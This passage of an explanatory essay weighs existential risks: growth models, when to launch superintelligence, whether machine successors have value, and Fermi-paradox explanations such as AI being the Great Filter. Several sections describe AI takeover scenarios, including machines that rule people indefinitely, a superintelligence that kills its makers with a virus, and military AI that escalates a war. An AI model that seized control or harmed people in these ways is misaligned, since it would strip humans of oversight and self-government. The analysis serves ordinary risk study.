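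The calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree and would accept less risk. He also leaves out safety spending, which might make it best to wait until the risk has fallen.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the opposite assumption, that standing still is dangerous too. In their basic model, the yearly risk *δ*(*A*) depends on the level of technology, *A*. The chance of surviving for ever is

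exp(−∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*),

where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. The integral adds up the risk at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there. If a century of progress carries a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is 9.5%. If people make the same progress in fifty years, it is 4.9%. This holds even if the yearly risk is rising, because every later level arrives sooner and also passes sooner.

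If technology stops advancing for good at any level that carries some risk, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Setbacks look worse in this model than in the calculation with three clocks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and new biological dangers of the past century again. If such setbacks happened enough times, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

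Speed helps only if the risk eventually falls towards zero, and the basic model gives no reason to expect this. In a fuller version, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. A poor society gains a lot from each extra unit of consumption, so it spends little on safety. As it becomes richer, extra consumption matters less and its future becomes more valuable, so it spends more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the total risk is finite and the society may survive for ever. In one simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Leaping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

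A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, people can become richer and safer at the same time. In Jones's model, stopping is safe, so wealth and safety conflict from the start.

The two models therefore differ less in their treatment of growth than in the kind of risk they assume. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, as Jones's model does, that each invention carries a fixed risk regardless of when it happens, the speed of development doesn't change the total risk unless people adjust their safety measures. Faster development can increase it if running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them in sequence. This could be true of AI if developers need to learn from one system before they build the next.

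### Whether wealth would make people careful

The hope that richer societies will buy more safety depends on someone acting for the whole of humanity. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early version of the model, one commenter objects that even rich states may spend on dangerous technology because they fear conquest. The Cold War supports this objection, because both superpowers kept adding warheads for decades while they became much richer. Richer countries have made cars and factories safer, but a government can regulate those without needing its rivals to agree.

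*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a problem of timing. If people fixed the values of powerful AI systems before realising that growth was increasing the risk of extinction, the systems might underestimate the danger and never devote resources to protection. A singularity could then end human control over safety decisions just before people became willing to act.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter suggests another objection, that the case for speed fails if AI makes the peak of the risk very high. That is wrong if everyone has to pass the peak anyway, because people gain more from shortening a more dangerous period. The commenter's proposal to lower the peak by spending more on safety, without slowing growth, is better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would probably agree with it, since they favour targeted safety measures and regard strict regulation as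 one of the main benefits of becoming richer.

The model's case for acceleration is weakest when technologies speed up unevenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if dangerous technology speeds up while protective technology and policy keep their old pace, faster progress can reduce the chance of survival from a positive number to zero. The biology studies give some reason to fear this pattern, because AI helped most with planning and design, while defences also need factories and approvals. The case for speeding up everything equally therefore gives little guidance on whether to speed up AI.

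### Whether to hurry or wait

A simple calculation can combine both kinds of risk. Let *h* be the yearly risk of self-destruction while people wait, and let *p* be the risk that a superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if they launch it now. Suppose that a successful launch would end the danger of self-destruction. Waiting another year then improves the chance of survival if safety research lowers *p* during that year by more than

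*h*(1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* is 20% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, or about one percentage point at first. If *h* is 0.5%, the threshold is 0.4 points, so people should wait about 16 years, until *p* has fallen to 9%. Waiting raises their overall chance of survival from 80% to 84%. If *h* is 2%, the threshold is 1.6 points and they should launch at once. The answer changes when *h* is 1.25%. This is within Alfano's range for the yearly risk from nuclear war, so it would be unclear whether to wait even if *p* were known.

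Waiting is worthwhile here only because safety research continues. If a halt also stops that research, *p* stays the same and people face the risk of self-destruction for longer without gaining anything. A setback that closed the laboratories might do this. Lowering *h*, for example by taking missiles off high alert, helps in every case because it makes waiting safer and so allows more time to prepare.

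The calculation counts only the survival of civilisation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead considers the interests of people alive now. They will all die eventually, but a superintelligence might cure ageing, so he compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Someone with 40 years left who would live another 1,400 if all went well could accept up to a 97% chance of death and still expect a longer life. Bostrom's more realistic models account for safety progress, people's preference for the near future, and the diminishing value of extra years. He still finds that high risks are often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, his best strategy is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully.

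This differs from his emphasis in 2014 mainly because he is asking a different question. In a forum version of the paper, he says that he left out the perspective of someone who wants to minimise existential risk, and that this perspective would matter for an overall judgement. From that perspective, a fifty-year delay that halved the risk could be well worth it, even though billions of people would die before the benefits arrived.

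Not everyone alive now would choose to launch advanced AI soon. Häggström (2026), in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Someone who thinks a launch is that dangerous, and that a few more years of research would make it safer, can prefer to wait for entirely selfish reasons. An 80-year-old has less reason to wait, because they have less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a delayed one.

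Those who decide may also have different interests from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the EA Forum, finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even higher ones. Sharing safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the total risk, because a reckless developer who learns them might launch a system that would otherwise have seemed too dangerous.

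Even people who agree to wait may gain less time than they expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how much a cut in the share of resources spent on AI research delays a given milestone. If *t* is the number of years to the milestone at full speed and *t*′ the number after the cut, then

e^(*γt*′) − 1 = *M*(e^(*γt*) − 1),

where *γ* is how fast the research effort grows and *M* is the factor by which the cut reduces it. Suppose the milestone is five years away and research grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year. If developers halve their research, *M* is 2, and the milestone arrives after 6.3 years instead of five. With no growth, the same cut would have delayed it by five years. Most of the research happens shortly before the milestone, when resources are greatest, so a developer that is still growing soon makes up for the cut.

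This favours a pause near the end over a smaller cut early on, and Bostrom's strategy also puts the pause there. Developers would then have a nearly finished system to study, and safety research might make faster progress than it could years earlier. But rivals would also have the most to gain by continuing at that point, and a government that feared losing the race would have the strongest reason to attack.

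## How the outcomes differ in permanence, value and visible traces

Most calculations about timing count every existential catastrophe as a total loss, whether it kills everyone or leaves them alive under machine rule. But humanity could recover from some losses, and people disagree about how bad others would be.

### What people could undo

Extinction is irreversible for humans, though another intelligent species might eventually evolve on Earth. In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models the evolution of intelligence as a series of hard steps that must all succeed before the planet becomes uninhabitable. By analogy, someone with one hour to pick five locks that take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours on average would almost always fail. In the rare successes, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks would each take about 14 minutes, with about 14 minutes left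 at the end.

Hanson reads the fossil record this way and estimates about 300 million years per hard step, roughly how much longer he expects the Earth to stay habitable. If other mammals survived us, they might need one more hard step, or none, to produce a species like ours. We can't tell which from the fossils, because the time a step took doesn't show how hard it was.

People can recover from a collapse if the survivors keep the means to rebuild and nothing kills them first. Estimates of the recovery time range from decades to tens of thousands of years.

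An AI takeover could last even if it killed nobody. Software can run indefinitely, with working copies replacing any that fail, whereas human tyrants grow old and quarrel with their heirs. How long a takeover would last depends on people's chance of regaining control each year, which nobody knows. If the chance were 1%, half of such takeovers would end within 69 years, and only about one in 23,000 would last a thousand. If it were 0.01%, about 90% would last a thousand years.

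In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) was optimistic that people would keep control. He expected them to keep the vote for themselves, tax fully automated companies, build human rights law into the companies' software and break up any company that grew too large. Law-abiding machines would suppress those that broke the law. These are sensible ways to prevent a takeover, but most of them depend on obedient machines, so they would be of little use once a takeover had happened.

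Moravec also saw how they might fail. In a 1995 interview with Wired, excerpted in Elon University's archive of predictions, he imagined a company going out of business and abandoning its robots in space, where they would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". People might have no way to reach these robots to shut them down, even if they could still shut down a machine on Earth.

How long a loss lasts can matter more than how severe it is. If a collapse destroyed nine tenths of what makes life worth living for a thousand years, the loss would equal 900 years of good life. If a machine takeover destroyed only a tenth but lasted a million years, the loss would be 100,000 years. This comparison assumes that distant years count as much as near ones and that one can put a figure on what people lose under machine rule, though there is no agreement on that figure.

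### Machines as heirs

Moravec did not think the loss would be great. He expected robots to take over nearly all essential work by about 2050, while people lived on pensions funded by taxes on robot companies. After this "long, comfortable retirement", he thought humanity would have produced a "worthy successor" or, depending on one's point of view, transformed itself into something new. The general-purpose robots he expected between 2000 and 2010 did not appear, but his view of what matters doesn't depend on those dates.

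People pass on culture as well as genes, and much of what they value is in the culture. Mathematics, music and kindness, for example, do not obviously need DNA. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that machines could carry on cultural evolution "without us, and without the genes that built us". Every human generation also dies and leaves the world to successors who do things differently, and parents rarely consider this a catastrophe. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec called intelligent machines "children of our minds" and expected them to share our goals and values.

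But children come to share many of their parents' values because they have the same kinds of needs and feelings and grow up among people. A machine shares human values only if its developers succeed in giving it those values. Even then, the values might not last. Hanson argues that the creatures whose purposes lead to the most reproduction end up dominating the future, and machines that copy themselves could undergo this selection very quickly. Human values may drift for the same reason, but the values of machines could drift much further in a century.

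The comparison with parents also fails if the children displace their parents, since few parents would accept that. According to Elon University, Moravec predicted in the Wired interview that machines would gently eliminate humans and remember them kindly, and he said that progress is "inflicted on people" as natural evolution is.

### Successors without feelings

Someone can agree that biology doesn't matter and still think most machine successors would be a disaster. If nobody feels anything, it is hard to see who would benefit from the machines' mathematics and music. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a highly advanced technological society without conscious beings and compared it to a Disneyland without children. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) similarly warns that the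 "continued presence of consciousness in the universe" may depend on strict regulation of AI.

The value of a future with conscious machines depends on their aims as well as their feelings. Conscious machines that cared only about calculating digits of pi would live without friendship, love, or curiosity about anything else. If machines suffered, the future could be worse than extinction.

Nobody has a reliable test for experience in machines, which is a problem for this view. A system may describe feelings only because it learned from people's descriptions of theirs, and one that never mentions feelings might have them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successors would feel anything and, if they did, a 50% chance that their aims would be worth having. If success on both counts is worth as much as a good human future, counted as 1, and every failure is worth 0, the takeover has an expected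 value of 0.25. That would be a terrible loss, but not as bad as extinction, unless the chance of widespread suffering cancelled the gain.

Aims very different from our own are also hard to judge. A medieval monk might have found a modern city's aims alien and godless, but he would have been wrong to think the city was no better than a ruin.

### Losing a say

For some people, the comfortable retirement Moravec describes would not make up for the loss of control. The Futurist (1999) reported his suggestion that robots might surpass us so far that we would live like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. Pets can be healthy and content, but people also want to decide which laws to live under, which risks to take and what to build. Someone who learned that another person had secretly arranged all their successes would feel cheated, even if their daily life stayed the same. On this view,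 a takeover harms people even if the machines are conscious, kind and wiser than any government.

However, most people have never had much influence over where civilisation goes, and many have lived good lives under governments they didn't choose. People ruled by machines might also keep most of what they care about if the machines let them run their own households and towns. This argument is weaker over long periods, because the subjects of an empire could hope that their grandchildren would govern themselves, and a permanent takeover would remove that hope.

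The table gives each view's verdict on four outcomes.

| Outcome | Heirs can carry on what matters | Experience and aims matter | People's own future matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and no machines remain | Total loss | Total loss | Total loss |
| Unfeeling machines replace humans | Small loss, if culture continues | Total loss | Total loss |
| Conscious machines with good aims replace humans | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | Total loss |
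| Humans live comfortably under machine rule | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | Large loss |

People who agree about every probability can therefore still disagree about whether self-destruction or a takeover is the greater danger.

### What an empty sky suggests

If other civilisations have faced the same dangers, their fate might be evidence about ours. Hanson starts by observing that nothing astronomers have seen looks engineered. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and a few willing travellers are enough to settle a new one. He thought self-copying machines weighing less than a kilogram might travel between the stars within a few centuries. Settlers would probably rearrange the places they reached, for example by turning asteroids into solar collectors, which would change how their stars looked from Earth.

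Civilisations have had plenty of time to spread through the galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, estimate that this would take a civilisation 1 to 100 million years, while the galaxy's thin disc is about 10 billion years old.

Hanson concludes that something makes it extremely rare for dead matter to develop into a civilisation that spreads through space, and he calls this the Great Filter. It might lie behind us, for example in the origin of life, or ahead of us, in a disaster that almost no civilisation survives. The easier it was to get this far, the worse our prospects are. His example combines nine hard biological steps, one step for getting the right sort of planet and one for surviving the near future. If each lets through one case in a hundred, all eleven together let through one in 10²², which is about enough to explain why none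 of the roughly 10²¹ stars he counts has produced such a civilisation.

A temporary setback is far too short to be the Great Filter. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports Bostrom's point that even a thousand years is insignificant for a civilisation that might last millions of years. Europe eventually rebuilt after the fall of Rome. Hanson likewise thinks a social collapse could contribute to the filter only if it left nothing that could recover.

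Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that civilisations don't fill the galaxy because they can't sustain exponential growth. This might be true of most civilisations, but one exception could be enough to fill the galaxy, so explanations based on what civilisations choose or can sustain have to hold for almost all of them.

### Biotechnology as the filter

Sotos proposes that the filter is destructive biotechnology in the hands of many people. In his survival formula, half of the remaining civilisations are lost in each median lifetime. After 80 median lifetimes, a fraction 2⁻⁸⁰ remains, or about one in 10²⁴, which matches his figure for the number of stars in the visible universe. In the example where 10,000 people have the technology, the median lifetime is about 700 years, so 80 lifetimes take only about 56,000 years.

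He argues that nearly every civilisation would face this danger. Evolution needs genes or something like them, and no genetic process is perfect, so there will be genetic diseases. Intelligent beings who want to live will learn to repair their genes, which will also teach them how to do harm. He expects them to learn this before they settle other planets, because interstellar travel is much harder. This is plausible, since a wish to be healthy is probably more common than interest in any particular weapon.

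Sotos's filter is weak on timing because it needs 56,000 years to work, while a civilisation that could send out settlers after 300 years would have to survive only that long. If the median lifespan were 700 years, 74% of civilisations would survive the first 300. Even with the 39-year median that follows from 180,000 capable biologists, about one in 200 would. Sotos would count settlements on several planets as separate civilisations, each with its own risk, so one attack would no longer end them all.

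If one civilisation in a million found a lasting defence, about that share would survive this danger, however long the others were exposed. That survival rate could still explain why we see no other civilisations, if civilisations are rare to begin with. Sotos needs to reduce their number by a factor of 10²⁴ only if nearly every star produces one. If only a million had ever existed, about one would remain after 20 median lifetimes.

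### Machines that could travel

A takeover is a weaker candidate for the filter, because the machines that replaced their makers could themselves spread and be visible. They would need no air or food, and could switch themselves off for the journey. Hanson expects the settlers of space to be machines in any case. If takeovers were common, we might see more activity in the sky than if civilisations died. Sotos suggests that malware might destroy machine civilisations comparatively easily, because software probably varies less than living things do. But a takeover would explain the silence only if nearly all machine civilisations died out, stayed at home or hid.

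Garrett argues that AI is the filter nonetheless. AI advances quickly because it depends mostly on computing, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. A civilisation therefore develops superintelligence while it still lives on only one planet. Even before superintelligence, rival groups might give AI control of their weapons, and a war could escalate far beyond what anyone intended. Later, a superintelligence might decide that people use too much energy and space, and release a lethal virus.

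He concedes that machines would be especially well suited to exploring space, but argues that the disaster would destroy them too. In an article for The Conversation, he describes military AI systems that fight each other and destroy the whole civilisation, including themselves. The machines' destruction is credible in a nuclear war that happens before they can maintain their own factories. It doesn't fit the virus scenario, because a superintelligence that killed its makers with a virus would still have its computers.

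Garrett also points out that astronomers have found no civilisations spanning whole star systems or galaxies. But that absence is part of the silence he set out to explain, so it can't show that AI is the cause.

His two accounts give different lifetimes for a civilisation able to communicate by radio. He estimates 100 to 200 years in the paper and less than 100 in the popular article, where he counts from 1960, when people could first exchange signals between the stars, to about 2040, when he expects superintelligence on Earth. Both figures are estimates based on guesses about when one species will develop one or two technologies.

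The paper puts the lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy that others could detect. With optimistic values for the other terms, this number is

*N* ≈ 0.01*L*,

where *L* is the average lifetime in years. Lifetimes of 100 to 200 years give one or two civilisations at a time, so it is unsurprising that radio searches have found none. But the same equation implies that a new civilisation appears every hundred years. At a steady rate, a hundred million would have arisen in ten billion years. If one in a million of them had left machines that spread, a hundred waves of settlement would have set out. Short lifetimes can explain why nobody is broadcasting now, but they don't explain why nobody has settled the galaxy.

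### What ten futures would leave behind

Blanco and colleagues asked what a distant observer would see of civilisations that collapse and recover. They simulated each of their ten futures 200 times, with these results:

| Future | Kind of civilisation | Average collapses in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | Authoritarian, short of resources | Nearly 10 |
| Restoration | Rebuilding after an earlier collapse | About 7.5 |
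| Living with the Land | Low-impact, within ecological limits | About 6.6 |
| Sword of Damocles | High technology, prone to cascading failure | About 4.5 |
| Ouroboros | Repeated growth and collapse | About 2 |
| Deus Ex Machina | Aggressive technological expansion | About 1.5 |
| Wild West | Deregulated and competitive | At least 1 |
| Transhumanism | Merged with its technology | None in about two thirds of runs |
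| Golden Age | Equal, with abundant resources | None |
| Out of Eden | In harmony with nature and machines | None |

Some of these results follow directly from the assumptions. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapse because in the model they face no hazards and use up no resources. Living with the Land collapses often because it has the highest rate of resource use of the ten, which is hard to reconcile with its description as a low-impact society.

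Blanco and colleagues then considered four gases that a telescope might detect in a planet's atmosphere. Nitrogen dioxide disappears within hours or days, so it could reveal a civilisation only while that civilisation is active. Two chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases once common in refrigerators, last about 55 and 140 years. Carbon tetrafluoride lasts for a thousand years or more.

Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* reports that, of ten futures, only Sword of Damocles leaves carbon tetrafluoride, and that Living with the Land, Transhumanism, Deus Ex Machina and Out of Eden leave no CFCs. That would mean the other six leave CFCs, but Blanco and colleagues count only five that do.

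Their formula for the chance of detecting a gas adds the share of time a civilisation is active to the gas's lifetime as a share of the thousand years, capped at 100%. In Restoration, where the civilisation is active 57% of the time, a gas that lasted 140 years would give a 71% chance of detection. This is probably too low, because the formula adds the gas's lifetime only once, even though the gas would linger after every collapse and outlast each dormant period of about 60 years. Some satellites could stay in orbit for 10,000 to 100,000 years. A civilisation that destroyed itself might therefore be visible for much longer than it lived, though only briefly compared with the age of the galaxy.

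Blanco and colleagues suggest that we may have detected no other civilisations because they are dormant for long periods, not because intelligent life is rare. But by their own numbers, even a civilisation in the Living with the Land scenario is active 38% of the time, so dormancy would reduce the number of active civilisations by less than a factor of three.

The simulation can't be used to compare self-destruction with takeover either. The ten futures that Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2025) devised include collapses but no extinctions. The model also leaves out settlement of the galaxy and how machine intelligence might change a civilisation's traces.

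### Whether life is simply rare

All these explanations assume that many civilisations arose. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that people are confident of this because they use a single best guess for each unknown number. In their example, nine things must go right for a star to produce a civilisation, and each has a probability between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or a hundred in a galaxy of 100 billion, so an empty galaxy looks practically impossible. But if each probability could be anywhere in the range, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21%, because several low values together make civilisations extremely rare.

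Using input ranges meant to reflect current science, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy before accounting for the fact that we have detected no other civilizations. Accounting for it raises the estimate to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations are included. The corresponding range for the observable universe is 39% to 85%.

The lack of any sign of alien civilisations mainly lowers estimates of how easily life begins, because that is the most uncertain number. The median share of suitable planets where life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of civilisations falls by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

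The ranges are based partly on judgement, and the one for the origin of life is enormous, but much narrower ranges would give the same conclusion. The conclusion would change if scientists reduced the uncertainty about the steps we have already passed to less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if it turned out to be extremely uncertain whether intelligent civilisations become detectable.

The LessWrong post *sia doomsday the filter is ahead* reaches a much gloomier conclusion, that the filter probably lies ahead of us. It uses the self-indication assumption, which favours possible worlds that contain more observers like oneself. In its example, the filter is equally likely to be at any of three stages. If it lies ahead, there are three times as many civilisations at our stage as in either other case, so the probability that it lies ahead rises from a third to three fifths. With realistic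 numbers of planets, the shift would be far larger. Philosophers disagree about the assumption, partly because it strongly favours universes with many observers even before considering any evidence of other civilisations.

Finding life that had begun independently on Mars would be better evidence. It would suggest that life starts easily, and Hanson's hope for our future would then depend on some later step being hard, such as the origin of complex cells or of language. If those steps were easy too, the absence of visible alien civilizations would be a serious warning. It would point to self-destruction more than to takeover by machines, unless the machines also died out or didn't spread into space in almost every case.
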